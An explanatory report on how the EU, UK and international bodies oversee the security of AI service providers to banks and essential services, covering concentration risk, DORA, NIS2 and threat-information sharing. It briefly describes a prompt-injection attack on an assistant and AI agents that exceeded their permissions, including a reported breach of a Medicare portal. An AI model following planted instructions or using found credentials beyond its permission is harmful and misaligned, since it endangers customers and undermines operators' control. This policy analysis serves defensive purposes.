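# Government oversight of the security of AI service providers, and how governments and companies share information about threats

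## What AI service providers are and how security rules can reach them

An AI service provider is a company that supplies artificial intelligence to other organisations as a service. Some, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are model developers, which train their own models. Others host models on their own machines or build products around models made by others. Banks, hospitals, power companies and public bodies buy from all three kinds of provider. Many of these buyers run critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, finance and health care whose failure would seriously harm a country.

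Governments have regulated the security of such organisations for a long time. Their AI suppliers are a newer problem, because a security failure at one supplier can reach many customers on the same day, and the rules that bind those customers may not apply to the supplier. Governments can respond in two broad ways: by making rules about how suppliers protect themselves, and by getting companies and agencies to share threat information, meaning facts about attackers and attacks (addresses, malicious files, methods) that help others defend themselves.

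### A bank's assistant and the companies behind it

A bank might put an assistant on its website to answer customers' questions and start simple payments. It buys the assistant from software vendor C, which has no model of its own. Each time a customer types a question, C's software adds instructions and some of the bank's data, then sends all of this text to a model made by developer A and hosted in cloud company B's data centres. The bank is the customer firm, and A, B and C are all AI service providers. The bank has a contract with C but may well have none with A or B.

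The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, has mapped this kind of chain. Its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) divides generative AI into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and the applications that people use. In the example, B supplies the cloud, A the model and C the application. In practice, the big technology companies increasingly sell several layers, so A and B may be the same company.

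*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Australian research agency CSIRO, defines the AI supply chain even more broadly, to include the documents an assistant consults, the software libraries that connect it to other tools, and the channels that deliver updates. An attacker who gets into any of these can cause the same fault in otherwise unrelated organisations.

### Four kinds of failure

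The most familiar failure is theft. An attacker breaks into C and takes the bank's customer records, or breaks into A and takes the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Ordinary security duties (encryption, access controls, telling the people whose data leaked) handle the first case fairly well. Stealing the weights does little direct harm to the bank but may harm everyone else, because the thief can run the model without A's safeguards.

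A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and can mistake one for the other. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker exploits this by placing instructions where the model will read them, without having to break into the system. A customer might send a bank's assistant an invoice with a hidden line telling it to reveal another customer's balance. Thapa and colleagues describe a more serious hypothetical case, in which a power grid operator uses a vendor's assistant that reads manuals, incident tickets and supplier notices. Somebody tampers with one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks like normal procedure. A tired operator accepts it, other tools reuse the same bad information, and the stress spreads to neighbouring systems. The case shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility, because the vendor chose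 the sources, the developer's model followed the planted text, and the operator accepted the recommendation.

The third kind of failure happens without an attacker, when a supplier's own AI agent (an AI system that takes actions with software tools) acts beyond its permission. An OpenAI agent did this when it breached an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026. In the example, A might run an agent to test its service, and the agent might use a password it came across to get into the bank's systems. Security rules designed for attacks by outside criminals are poorly suited to this kind of failure.

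Finally, the service can stop because B has an outage or A withdraws the model. No data is lost, but the assistant stops working. How much this matters depends on what the bank uses the service for. Losing a chatbot is a nuisance, but losing a fraud filter may mean stopping card payments. There is some evidence that outages already affect financial markets. The FSB cites a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that ChatGPT outages coincided with changes in trading volume, the variability of returns, and the gap between buying and selling prices.

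Keeping the four apart is useful because a remedy for one can be useless or harmful for another. For example, a second supplier on standby is the obvious protection against an outage, but it also means that two companies hold the bank's data, and a thief could steal it from either.

### Concentration risk

Concentration risk is the danger that many organisations fail together because they depend on the same supplier. Suppose 40 banks each run an AI assistant, and each supplier fails on 1% of days. If every bank has its own supplier and the suppliers fail independently, the chance that all 40 assistants fail on a given day is 0.01⁴⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁰, which is effectively zero. Five or more would fail on the same day only about once in 55 years. If all the banks share one supplier, all 40 assistants fail together on 1% of days, or three or four times a year.

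The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, at 40 × 0.01 = 0.4 a day, or 146 a year. With separate suppliers, at least one bank is down on about a third of all days, but hardly anyone outside that bank notices, because its customers can use a second card or wait. With a shared supplier, months pass without a failure, and then every bank is down at once and customers have no other bank to use.

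The banks may believe they have separate suppliers when they don't, because 40 different vendors can all rely on developer A. A large supplier may also be better at its job, and the FSB acknowledges that well-resourced suppliers can improve a bank's resilience. If the shared supplier fails on only 0.1% of days, total failures drop tenfold, but all 40 banks still go down together about once every three years. Whether that is better depends on how much worse a joint failure is than 40 scattered ones. Attackers also choose their targets, and will put far more effort into a supplier that gives them access to 40 banks.

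The best public figures on concentration in the real market are British and getting old. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms were already using AI and that a third of all uses came from outside suppliers. The FSB reports from the same survey that the top three cloud companies accounted for about three-quarters of cloud use, and that the top three model providers made up 44% of those that firms named, up from 18% in 2022. Very roughly, if the top three in each group had equal shares, ten of the 40 banks would be on the same cloud and six would use the same developer's models. The all-or-nothing case therefore overstates concentration, though the trend is towards it.

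The firms rated only about 16% of the AI uses they bought from outside suppliers as highly material, which suggests that a joint failure in 2024 would have caused embarrassment more than serious harm. That may have changed. The regulators are running the survey again, and the law firm Burges Salmon (2026) expects results by the end of the year.

### The means a government has

Governments can reach A, B and C in two main ways. Under indirect oversight, the law puts duties on the customer, such as a bank, which has to pass them on to the supplier, mostly by contract. Under direct oversight, a regulator has its own legal power to examine, instruct or penalise the supplier. Direct oversight often starts with designation, a formal decision that names a company or a whole industry as critical and so brings it under a regime. The United Kingdom's rules for critical third parties, for instance,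 allow cloud companies to be designated. Governments also have some other means, and most countries use a mixture.

| Means | Whom it binds in the example | What makes it strong or weak |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on customer firms | The bank, and C through the contract | It works where the bank can credibly refuse to buy, and fades with each further step down the chain to A and B. |
| Direct oversight by designation | Whichever of A, B and C the government names | The regulator can demand evidence itself, but has no such power over a company that nobody has named yet. |
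| Duties on developers or products | A for its model, C for its software | One duty protects every customer at once, provided the law covers the running service as well as the model's release. |
| Compulsory incident reports | Any company the law lists | They help when the deadline is short and the definition of an incident fits what happened, and they always come after the harm. |
| Purchasing rules | Any supplier that wants the government's business | They bite where the government is a large customer and leave sales to private banks alone. |
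| Voluntary sharing | Nobody | Companies that trust each other can share within hours, and a company with something to hide can keep quiet. |

Another gap in purchasing rules is that conditions on buying AI don't cover AI that turns up in a product an agency already has. In April, the Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies had reportedly more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, and that in some instances vendors had introduced AI where the agency had set no requirement for it.

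### Why act, and why hold back

The argument for acting starts from the bank's weak position. For generative AI, the FSB thinks it is mostly unrealistic to expect a bank to question A about how it guards its model, send in auditors, and walk away if the answers are poor. Building a comparable model in-house would cost so much that a bank often has to accept what the developers offer or do without generative AI. Financial institutions also have a "limited ability" to monitor AI companies, and in many cases they have no formal contract with the model's developer. The bank therefore cannot fulfil a duty to supervise A.

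Concentration makes this worse. When the bank picks vendor C, it weighs its own 1% of bad days. It has no reason to consider that 39 other banks picked the same vendor, and it usually can't find out. Only somebody who collects data across all the banks can see the overlap, which in practice means a public authority.

International guidance has so far mostly addressed the customers of AI providers rather than the providers themselves. In June the FSB (2026) proposed 12 "sound practices" for financial institutions that adopt AI, two of them on cyber, technology and third-party risk. They set no international standard, and the FSB said it had not developed them for the recent risks from frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The Cyber Risk Institute, an industry body, replied that practices inside each institution "may not fully address" risks such as third-party concentration,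 but it asked for more analysis, not new powers. The FSB released its guidance in October, still with 12 practices (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*).

In between, the FSB's chair had sounded more worried when he warned the G20 on 31 August about the risks from frontier models, in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026). He asked authorities to support the safe release of models and asked financial institutions to ensure that their critical suppliers are resilient (FSB, 2026), so even he left customers responsible for their suppliers' resilience.

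There are also serious reasons to hold back, and the best documented is duplication between rules. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (July 2026) counted 117 US federal cybersecurity regulations for private companies, from 37 agencies. Of these, 80 require companies to report something to the government and 48 require reports of incidents. Finance alone has 15 regulations on incident reporting, from eight agencies. If C leaks the bank's data, the bank may have to send several of those agencies similar reports by different deadlines. Companies on GAO's panels said such work takes time away from responding to the incident.

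There are reasons to discount this a little. GAO calls the requirements "potentially" duplicative because it compared types of rules and did not follow companies through actual incidents, and no bank is likely to fall under all 15. The complaint about time also comes from companies that would like fewer rules. But similar complaints keep coming up. *GAO report spotlights industry's concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations* (Geller, 2026) described another GAO report in September in which representatives of three critical infrastructure sectors said that conflicting and redundant rules made their jobs much harder.

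Another worry is that regulators don't know enough. In early 2025 the FSB surveyed its members and got 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. They had no agreed definition of AI. Only a few asked which AI services were critical, and the FSB saw little evidence that authorities were looking closely at whether banks could switch suppliers. An authority in that position could easily designate the wrong company. But this only partly counts against designation, because the authorities' own surveys generally went to banks and left out the AI suppliers, and a regulator that can question only customers will know about as much as they do.

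Rules may also slow the defensive use of AI. The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body for large banks, welcomed the FSB's remark that not adopting AI can itself create risks, and urged that the sound practices not become prescriptive rules (GFMA 2026). An example in the FSB's June consultation gives this concern some support. A large international bank has an AI agent that looks for new fraud patterns and proposes detection rules, which staff approve before they take effect. With the agent's help, the bank's fraud losses in the first half of its 2026 financial year were more than a fifth lower than a year earlier. A before-and-after figure from a single bank is weak evidence of how much the agent contributed, and this bank built the system itself, so rules for outside vendors might hardly have delayed it. Those rules would have more effect on a smaller bank that has to buy such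 a tool.

Some US lawmakers lean towards restraint because they think existing law may already be enough to deal with AI-driven cyber threats. Members indicated this at a House subcommittee hearing on 2 December 2026, White reported in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*.

### The GAO assessment of November 2026

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment released on 20 November, includes both sides of this argument. GAO reviewed literature and agency documents, interviewed people in government, universities and industry, and held an expert meeting over several days. The assessment summarizes informed opinion but does not measure whether any rule works.

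The paper deals more with AI as a tool for attackers and defenders than with the security of AI suppliers. In one example from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to run a widespread attack, getting into devices that had weak passwords and no second login step. However, multiple experts named fragmented regulation and insufficient data sharing as key challenges, and both are directly relevant to suppliers.

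GAO then lists 16 policy options under four goals, but recommends none of them. The goals are better guidance and practices, research, governing AI tools throughout their life, and the workforce. Some options address the failures described above. A rule-based fallback for critical security functions would help when a service stops, and requiring human authorisation for consequential actions would restrain an agent. Judging by their titles, none would give a regulator the power to examine developer A or cloud company B. The closest option would keep autonomous AI out of consequential functions until someone has certified it.

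The two options that matter most for suppliers are harmonising cybersecurity requirements and improving the sharing of threat information. The second also has support in *AI Security Priorities* (2026), for which Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank what the field should do. Sharing information and incidents came second in importance, and protocols for auditing AI companies came seventh. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits, and they disclose this. They don't list information sharing among the recommendations that serve Irregular's business, so its high ranking is a bit easier to trust.

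The two options also conflict. Compulsory reports are one of the main ways a government learns about attacks, but each new reporting duty adds to the burden that companies complain about. A common form would ease the conflict. The FSB has already published one for finance, the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange, which can also cover incidents at AI suppliers. However, a common form would not settle disagreements between agencies about what counts as an incident or how soon companies must report it.

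## The European Union's rules for suppliers to banks and essential services

The European Union oversees the suppliers of its financial firms both indirectly and directly. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, places duties on banks, insurers, payment companies, exchanges and most other financial firms. It also gives EU authorities power over the technology suppliers that the whole sector depends on. A second law, the NIS2 directive, covers hospitals, power companies and other essential services, and some of the digital companies that serve them.

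Both laws date from December 2022, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and neither has a category for model developers. DORA covers suppliers of information and communication technology (ICT) services. The definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, includes digital and data services that a company provides through ICT systems on an ongoing basis. A model that customers query over the internet seems to fit this easily. A bank that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines probably has no ICT supplier for that model, because nobody is providing an ongoing service. That gap may come to matter, since in October *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that regulators were asking banks about Chinese-built models, some of which anyone can download.

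### What a bank must obtain from its suppliers

A bank might buy an assistant from vendor C, which uses developer A's model in cloud company B's data centres. Article 28 of DORA (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database) requires the bank to investigate C, assess the risks of the deal and look for conflicts of interest before it signs. The bank may only contract with a supplier that meets appropriate security standards. It must also decide whether the assistant supports a "critical or important function", because the stricter contract terms apply only if it does. An assistant that starts payments might qualify, but one that explains opening hours wouldn't.

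Under Article 29, the bank must also consider concentration, but only its own. It must ask whether it already has several contracts for important functions with C or closely connected companies, and whether C would be hard to replace. Supervisors can see how many other banks chose C, because every bank keeps a register of its technology contracts and must give it to them on request.

Article 30 sets out what the contract must contain. C must state where it processes and stores data, protect that data and return it if C goes out of business. It must also help the bank in an incident, free of charge or at a price agreed beforehand, and cooperate with the bank's supervisors. If the assistant supports a critical function, C must also keep tested continuity plans, warn the bank of anything that could seriously affect the service, and take part in the bank's threat-led penetration tests, in which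 authorised testers imitate real attackers' methods. The bank, its appointed auditors and its supervisor get "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit".

The bank must also be able to end the contract if C's security proves weak. For critical functions, it needs a tested exit plan with alternatives already identified, and C must keep the service running for a transition period while the bank moves. These measures protect the bank when a relationship ends in an orderly way, but they help much less if B has a sudden outage or A withdraws its model overnight, since neither of them promised the bank anything. The bank must have its own contingency measures for those cases.

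These terms bind A or B only if C passes them on. The bank's contract must state whether C may subcontract important parts of the service and on what conditions, and the bank must consider whether a long chain of subcontractors would stop it from monitoring the service properly. But a small vendor that buys from A on standard terms can't easily demand the right to inspect A's offices. The Financial Stability Board's doubts about banks' bargaining power apply even more to C.

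Every bank in the EU has to ask for the same terms, so a developer that refuses them risks losing all of those banks as customers. Something similar has already happened with cloud companies. The law firm Goodwin, which advises technology suppliers on such contracts, expects in *Frontier AI and DORA* that banks' checks on frontier AI developers will become as thorough as those on cloud services. DORA also makes audits easier to accommodate. Banks can share auditors, so 40 banks could rely on one audit of a developer instead of each sending a team. A supplier can also agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect the rights of its other customers.

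If a bank neglects these duties, its national supervisor can fine it, even where the weakness is A's. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, compared the maximum fines in selected member states. It found ceilings from 5% of yearly turnover in Spain to 10% in Sweden, and fixed ceilings from €2 million in the Czech Republic to €20 million in Italy.

Article 45 of DORA also allows, but does not require, financial firms to share information about attacks within trusted groups. Firms that join must protect confidential and personal data and tell their supervisors that they have joined. The groups decide whether to include technology suppliers, so A might see warnings about attacks on its own model only if the banks invite it to join.

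### How a supplier comes under direct oversight

The second layer of DORA doesn't depend on contracts. Three EU bodies, the European Banking Authority, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), can jointly designate a supplier as critical to the financial sector. Together they go by the name of the European Supervisory Authorities. Article 31 gives them four criteria, and they must consider all of them:

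- how badly financial services would suffer if the supplier failed on a large scale, given the number of its customers and their total assets
- how many systemically important institutions rely on it, and how closely other firms are tied to those institutions
- how far firms rely on it for critical or important functions, whether directly or through subcontractors
- how hard it is to replace, because there are few alternatives or because moving away would be slow, expensive or risky

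Developer A could qualify without any contract with a bank, because the third criterion counts reliance through subcontractors. The same criterion may also give A its best argument against designation. British firms rated few of their bought-in AI uses as highly material in 2024, and a model that mostly drafts emails isn't critical in DORA's sense, however many banks use it. The fourth criterion could count for or against A. Few developers have comparable models, which makes A harder to replace, but C can probably switch its software to a different model and retest it much faster than a bank could move all its systems out of B's data centres.

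A supplier can also volunteer. It submits a reasoned application to one of the authorities, and they have six months to decide.

### What the overseer can do

One of the three authorities acts as Lead Overseer for each designated supplier. It is the authority responsible for the firms that hold the largest share of assets among the supplier's customers, so a company that mainly serves large banks would normally get the European Banking Authority. The Lead Overseer assesses the supplier's security, premises and testing, how promptly it reports incidents to customers, and how easily customers can take their data elsewhere. It can demand documents, question staff and inspect sites, with a team that includes national supervisors. The supplier pays for the oversight through fees.

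The Lead Overseer makes recommendations within three months of finishing an investigation or inspection. These may cover matters such as encryption, how quickly the supplier installs security updates, and contract terms that make it a single point of failure. In some circumstances, the Lead Overseer can recommend that a supplier not use a subcontractor outside the EU for critical work.

The word "recommendation" is accurate, because the Lead Overseer has no power to fine a supplier for rejecting one. It can impose a penalty only when a supplier withholds information, resists an investigation or inspection, or fails to report on what it did about earlier recommendations. Before paying anything, the supplier has at least 30 days to comply. After that, Article 35 allows a daily payment of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover in the previous business year, for no more than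 six months:

maximum payment per day = 1% × (yearly worldwide turnover ÷ 365)

A supplier with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year takes in €100 million a day, so it would pay at most €1 million a day, or about €180 million over 182 days. Because the limit is 1% of daily turnover for about half a year, the total can't exceed roughly 0.5% of annual turnover, whatever the supplier's size. A company with something serious to hide might prefer to pay. The formula uses the critical provider's turnover, but Article 35 doesn't specify whether that means the whole group or only the subsidiary that the authorities named, which could be far smaller.

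A supplier that receives a recommendation has 60 days to accept it or explain why it won't. If it gives no answer or an inadequate one, the Lead Overseer normally names the supplier publicly and describes the failing. National supervisors tell their banks about the risk, and the banks must take it into account. If a bank doesn't, its supervisor can warn it and then, as a last resort, order it to suspend its use of the service or end the contract.

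So direct oversight relies on the customer firms when it needs the most force. This can work, since no supplier wants its EU customers ordered to leave. But the authorities pick suppliers partly because they are hard to replace. Before ordering banks to drop one, a supervisor must weigh the disruption to the banks and give them time to move. If 40 banks had no alternative supplier, B could reasonably doubt that the order would ever come.

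### The first 19 designations

The authorities announced their first designations on 18 November 2025. They had gone through the registers of firms' contracts, assessed suppliers against the criteria with national supervisors, and considered the companies' objections, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) has 19 names, which fall roughly into five groups:

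| Main business | Designated companies |
|---|---|
| Cloud services and business software | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP |
| Consulting and running IT systems | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services |
| Telecoms | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| Data centres | Equinix, InterXion |
| Financial data and software | Bloomberg, Fidelity National Information Services, LSEG Data and Risk |

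None of the listed companies is a specialist model developer, though some sell models. The list doesn't explain why each company was included, but the announcement refers to services ranging "from core infrastructure to business and data services" and doesn't mention AI, so it's unlikely that any company was listed for its models. The Lead Overseer can still examine any of their services that support a bank's critical functions, and others where necessary. It could therefore examine a model that a bank gets from Google Cloud, but it has no such power over OpenAI or Anthropic when the bank buys from them directly.

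In the example, B is probably on the list, and A and C are not. The Lead Overseer can ask B about companies B has outsourced operations to. That wouldn't help much with A if A only rents B's servers.

The authorities' data collection may also have made developers harder to identify. The registers record a firm's contracts, so A shows up clearly only if banks also record C's suppliers. The authorities have to update the list every year, which should help as AI use grows, provided the registers cover enough of the supply chain.

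It's too early to tell whether the oversight prevents failures. In an article on concentration risk under DORA, Lalone and Watson point to three large outages in 2025, at Google Cloud in June, Amazon Web Services in October, and Microsoft's Azure soon afterwards. All three companies are on the list, which suggests that the authorities chose relevant companies, but the outages came before the designations and so can't show whether designation prevents failures. A-Team Insight, a trade publication on financial technology, thought it more telling that suppliers missing from the list had also caused disruptive incidents. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) reported a first official figure in June. The one-third share gives a baseline for later years, though it doesn't show how many customers each failure affected.

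### Supervisors turn to frontier models

On 7 July 2026 the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, warned that frontier models would help attackers in the short to medium term, because attackers could use them to find vulnerabilities and carry out attacks faster and on a larger scale. It thought the same models would probably strengthen defences eventually. PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026) quotes the board as seeing "strategic dependency and geopolitical risks" because the leading AI companies are based outside the EU. According to Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans*, the board also worried that financial institutions have very different resources, so the weakest could endanger the rest.

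Most of this concerns criminals who use AI against banks, and would apply even if banks bought no AI. Only the point about dependency concerns suppliers, and the board responded that the EU should build its own capacity and expertise.

On the same day, the European Commission published its EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence, which is a policy plan, not a law. Goodwin says the plan treats frontier models as both a danger and a help. The same model that lets an attacker automate the search for weak points can help a bank detect and respond to the attack.

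The three Supervisory Authorities turned the plan into more practical expectations with a joint statement on 31 July. They encouraged financial firms to keep complete inventories of their systems, including AI components, and to install security updates sooner. They also asked for continuous monitoring and tests of whether a firm could recover if several systems failed at once. The suggested measures included enforcing security standards across the supply chain, according to Linklaters' *EU supervisors suggest how financial firms should prevent detect and manage AI*.

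As Goodwin stresses, the statement creates no new legal duties for suppliers, but Goodwin expects customer firms to ask more searching questions. A bank may now want to know how A controls the development and release of its models, how those models are known to fail, and which cloud companies A depends on. If the bank has no contract with A, it has to ask C, which may not be able to get answers.

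Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that the authorities had begun "targeted engagement" with some of the designated companies to learn how those companies assess and reduce the risks of frontier models. This approach had a clear limit, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the list of 19. Only days earlier, both had admitted that models they were developing were behind security incidents.

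Meanwhile the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, used its power over the suppliers' customers. Linklaters reports that in a letter that July, the ECB told banks to address without delay the cyber resilience weaknesses its supervisors had already found. This is probably the quickest step a supervisor can take, since it needs no new designation.

### The Paris conference of December 2026

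Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria for designation in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight under DORA, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework. The officials announced no designation and gave no timetable. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) describes their remarks as meaning only that DORA could "eventually" cover such companies.

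Designation would appeal to the companies because they could show every bank that an EU authority examines them. They might then face fewer separate questions, although the banks would keep their own duties. The burden would be modest for a large developer, consisting of some fees, inspections, and a small maximum fine. Companies can express interest without committing to anything, but applying voluntarily would show how serious they are. Any of them could apply now and would have an answer within six months.

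Even then, designation would be slow to improve security. If the Lead Overseer inspected A and found that it installed security updates too late, the recommendation could take three months and A's reply another 60 days, so five months might pass before A had to accept or refuse. That is a very long time if the Systemic Risk Board is right about how fast attackers can now find vulnerabilities. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls in the same week for authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies.

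### How much hold the EU has over US companies

Risk managers at financial firms also questioned, soon after the first designations, whether EU authorities can compel US companies to act, according to *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026). The article adds that control over cloud companies could stay limited even though some of the listed entities are EU subsidiaries. The list names European entities for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but US entities for IBM, Bloomberg and Kyndryl.

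The text of DORA gives the doubters considerable support. Under Article 36, the Lead Overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the other country's authorities have been notified and don't object. If A keeps its models and security staff in California, the most important inspection would therefore need A's permission. Without it, the Lead Overseer must rely on the facts and documents available and record what it couldn't check.

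The EU's power over foreign suppliers comes from its market. Financial firms may use a designated supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of being designated, which gives the authorities a company that is subject to European courts. If a supplier opposes an inspection ordered by the Lead Overseer, national supervisors can require banks to end their contracts with it. The authorities can also work with regulators abroad, and in January 2026 they signed a cooperation agreement with the British regulators, which have a comparable regime.

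This reply is fairly convincing for B, which has data centres in Europe that inspectors can enter and European customers it wants to keep. It is weaker for A, whose EU subsidiary might be little more than a sales office. It also doesn't address the dependency that the Systemic Risk Board described. If the US government told A to stop serving foreign banks, A's subsidiary in Dublin couldn't keep the model running, and the banks would have only their own fallback plans to protect them.

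### NIS2 and essential services

If a hospital buys C's assistant, the main EU security law is NIS2, and DORA doesn't apply. NIS2 covers 18 sectors, including energy, transport, health, drinking water, waste water, public administration, food, chemicals and some manufacturing. Most medium-sized and large organisations in these sectors must manage their security risks and report serious incidents. NIS2 is a directive, so it takes effect through national laws, which can differ in detail.

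Under Article 21, the hospital's security measures must cover its supply chain, in particular its relationships with "direct suppliers or service providers". The hospital must consider the vulnerabilities specific to each of them and the quality of their security practices. Because the article refers to "direct" suppliers, the hospital has to examine C but has no explicit duty to look past C to A and B. NIS2 also lacks DORA's detailed list of contract terms, so a hospital has less to cite when C refuses an audit.

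NIS2 goes further than DORA in another respect, because it regulates some digital suppliers directly, without having to name each one. They include providers of cloud computing, data centres and managed services (running or maintaining IT systems for others). NIS2 clearly covers B, whether or not its customers are banks. The possible fines are also larger. For the most important organisations, which include large cloud companies, the national maximum must be at least €10 million or 2% of the whole corporate group's worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. With a turnover of €36.5 billion, that is €730 million, four times the most that DORA allows. The fines can apply to poor security itself as well as to a refusal to cooperate.

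Developing models isn't one of the directive's categories. A developer that only publishes a model for others to download almost certainly isn't covered. If it runs the model for customers over the internet, it might count as a cloud provider, since the directive treats software that customers use remotely as cloud computing. C could count on the same basis, or as a managed service provider. National authorities and courts would have to settle this, and a developer has little reason to adopt the broader interpretation voluntarily.

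| Rule | Developer A | Cloud company B | Vendor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA: the bank's duties | Only if C passes the terms on | Only if C passes the terms on | Yes, by contract |
| DORA: direct oversight | Not so far | Yes, if it is one of the 19 | Only if the authorities designate it |
| NIS2: a hospital's supply-chain duty | No explicit duty | No explicit duty | Yes, as a direct supplier |
| NIS2: the supplier's own duties | Perhaps, if running a model counts as cloud computing | Yes | Perhaps, as a cloud or managed service provider |

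B therefore answers to two sets of supervisors. To spare B from doing the same work twice, DORA requires the Lead Overseer to take account of NIS2 and, where necessary, consult the national authorities in charge of it. These two laws cover A least, although it may know the most about how the model can fail. The EU AI Act partly fills this gap by binding model developers directly.

Member states had to adopt national laws implementing NIS2 by 17 October 2024 and apply them from the next day, but most missed the deadline. The Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 that November, and in May 2025 it sent a further formal warning to 19. In January 2026 it proposed targeted amendments, mainly to simplify compliance and clarify which companies the directive covers.

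There is still little research on what NIS2 changes inside companies. In *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation*, Galvão, Coelho and Campos (2026) worked with a large European manufacturer that wanted to align with the directive. They indexed the directive's provisions, assessed how the company fitted within its scope, and picked out the provisions that could lead to practical measures. They then compared these with what the company already did and wrote guidance for the areas that needed most work, including suppliers and other third parties.

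Galvão and colleagues write that managers and engineers find the NIS2 directive's language hard to interpret, and that it doesn't correspond to particular technical controls. They say companies that look for help find a large number of overlapping security frameworks, many of them very long. They also cite earlier work by Van 't Schip, who thought that NIS2 strengthens accountability in supply chains but may overlook their technical complexity.

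The study shows that one large company with its own IT team could turn the directive into a plan, but not that the plan would lead to fewer successful attacks. A small hospital would find the same work considerably harder, and one of the hardest parts would be judging an AI vendor whose product depends on someone else's model.

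## The United Kingdom's oversight of critical third parties

The United Kingdom left the EU before DORA and NIS2 existed, and it has been building its own counterparts to both. In finance, the Treasury (the finance ministry) can name a supplier as a critical third party, and the financial regulators can then impose binding rules on it. By the end of November 2026 the Treasury had named nine suppliers, not including OpenAI or Anthropic. For hospitals, energy companies and other essential services, the government has introduced a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in Parliament.

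### How the Treasury names a supplier

Under section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Treasury can designate a company if a failure or disruption of its services "could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system". It may consider several services from one company together, so a supplier could qualify even if no single service is vital. Because the test includes confidence, a failure that frightened savers might meet it even if nobody lost money.

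Reed, Austria and colleagues expect all the major model developers to become candidates for designation once British finance depends on their models (*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Queen Mary University of London, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* that the test for designation also applies to companies that supply no technology, which makes it broader than DORA's.

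The Treasury usually starts with a recommendation from the regulators, though it can act without one. The regulators are the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). If the Treasury sees merit in a recommendation, it writes to the company, which has three months to respond. The Treasury then has up to three more months to decide, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*. The Treasury also tells the company which of its services are "material", because more detailed rules apply to those. If the Treasury had written to developer A on 1 December 2026, A might not have had an answer until June 2027.

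The Treasury designates individual legal entities, so it must also work out which company in a large group provides the service. In a letter to MPs quoted in HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*, it said that designation implies no judgement about the quality or security of a service. AI companies that hope to reassure banks by joining such a regime will therefore probably gain less from the British one than they might expect.

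### What a designated company must do

The regulators' rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but apply to a company only from the day it is designated, so they bound no company for the first year and a half. They start with six Fundamental Rules, much like the principles banks already follow. For example, a supplier must act with integrity, manage its risks effectively and be open with each regulator. More specific rules cover governance, cyber resilience, changes to systems, the supplier's own supply chain, and the handling and reporting of incidents.

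Each year the company must send the regulators a self-assessment with evidence that it complies, and attend a meeting about its main risks, according to Linklaters (2026). It must also test how its services would cope with severe scenarios and rehearse its response to an incident. During an incident, it must keep the regulators and its customers informed. If cloud company B had an outage, it would therefore have to keep 40 banks informed, and the regulators could enforce this whatever the banks' contracts said.

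The regulators can demand information from the company, and they have published guidance on reports by "skilled persons", who are outside experts. Morrison Foerster lists three main sanctions for a company that breaks the rules, none of which is a fine. The regulators can censure the company publicly, attach conditions to its services, or prohibit it from making new arrangements with financial firms or continuing to serve them.

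These powers go further than those of DORA's Lead Overseer, which can only recommend improvements. In Britain, poor security can itself break a rule, and the regulators can act against the supplier directly. They can also stop short of a complete ban and prohibit only new contracts, which would cost B money while its existing customers kept their service. A complete ban would be as hard to use as it is in the EU.

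These arrangements are largely untested. The regulators promise a "proportionate" approach, but Morrison Foerster says it isn't clear what that will mean in practice. The regulators also haven't decided how to recover the cost of this oversight. In November they asked for views on the question by 19 January 2027, as Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reported.

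### The nine companies and their AI models

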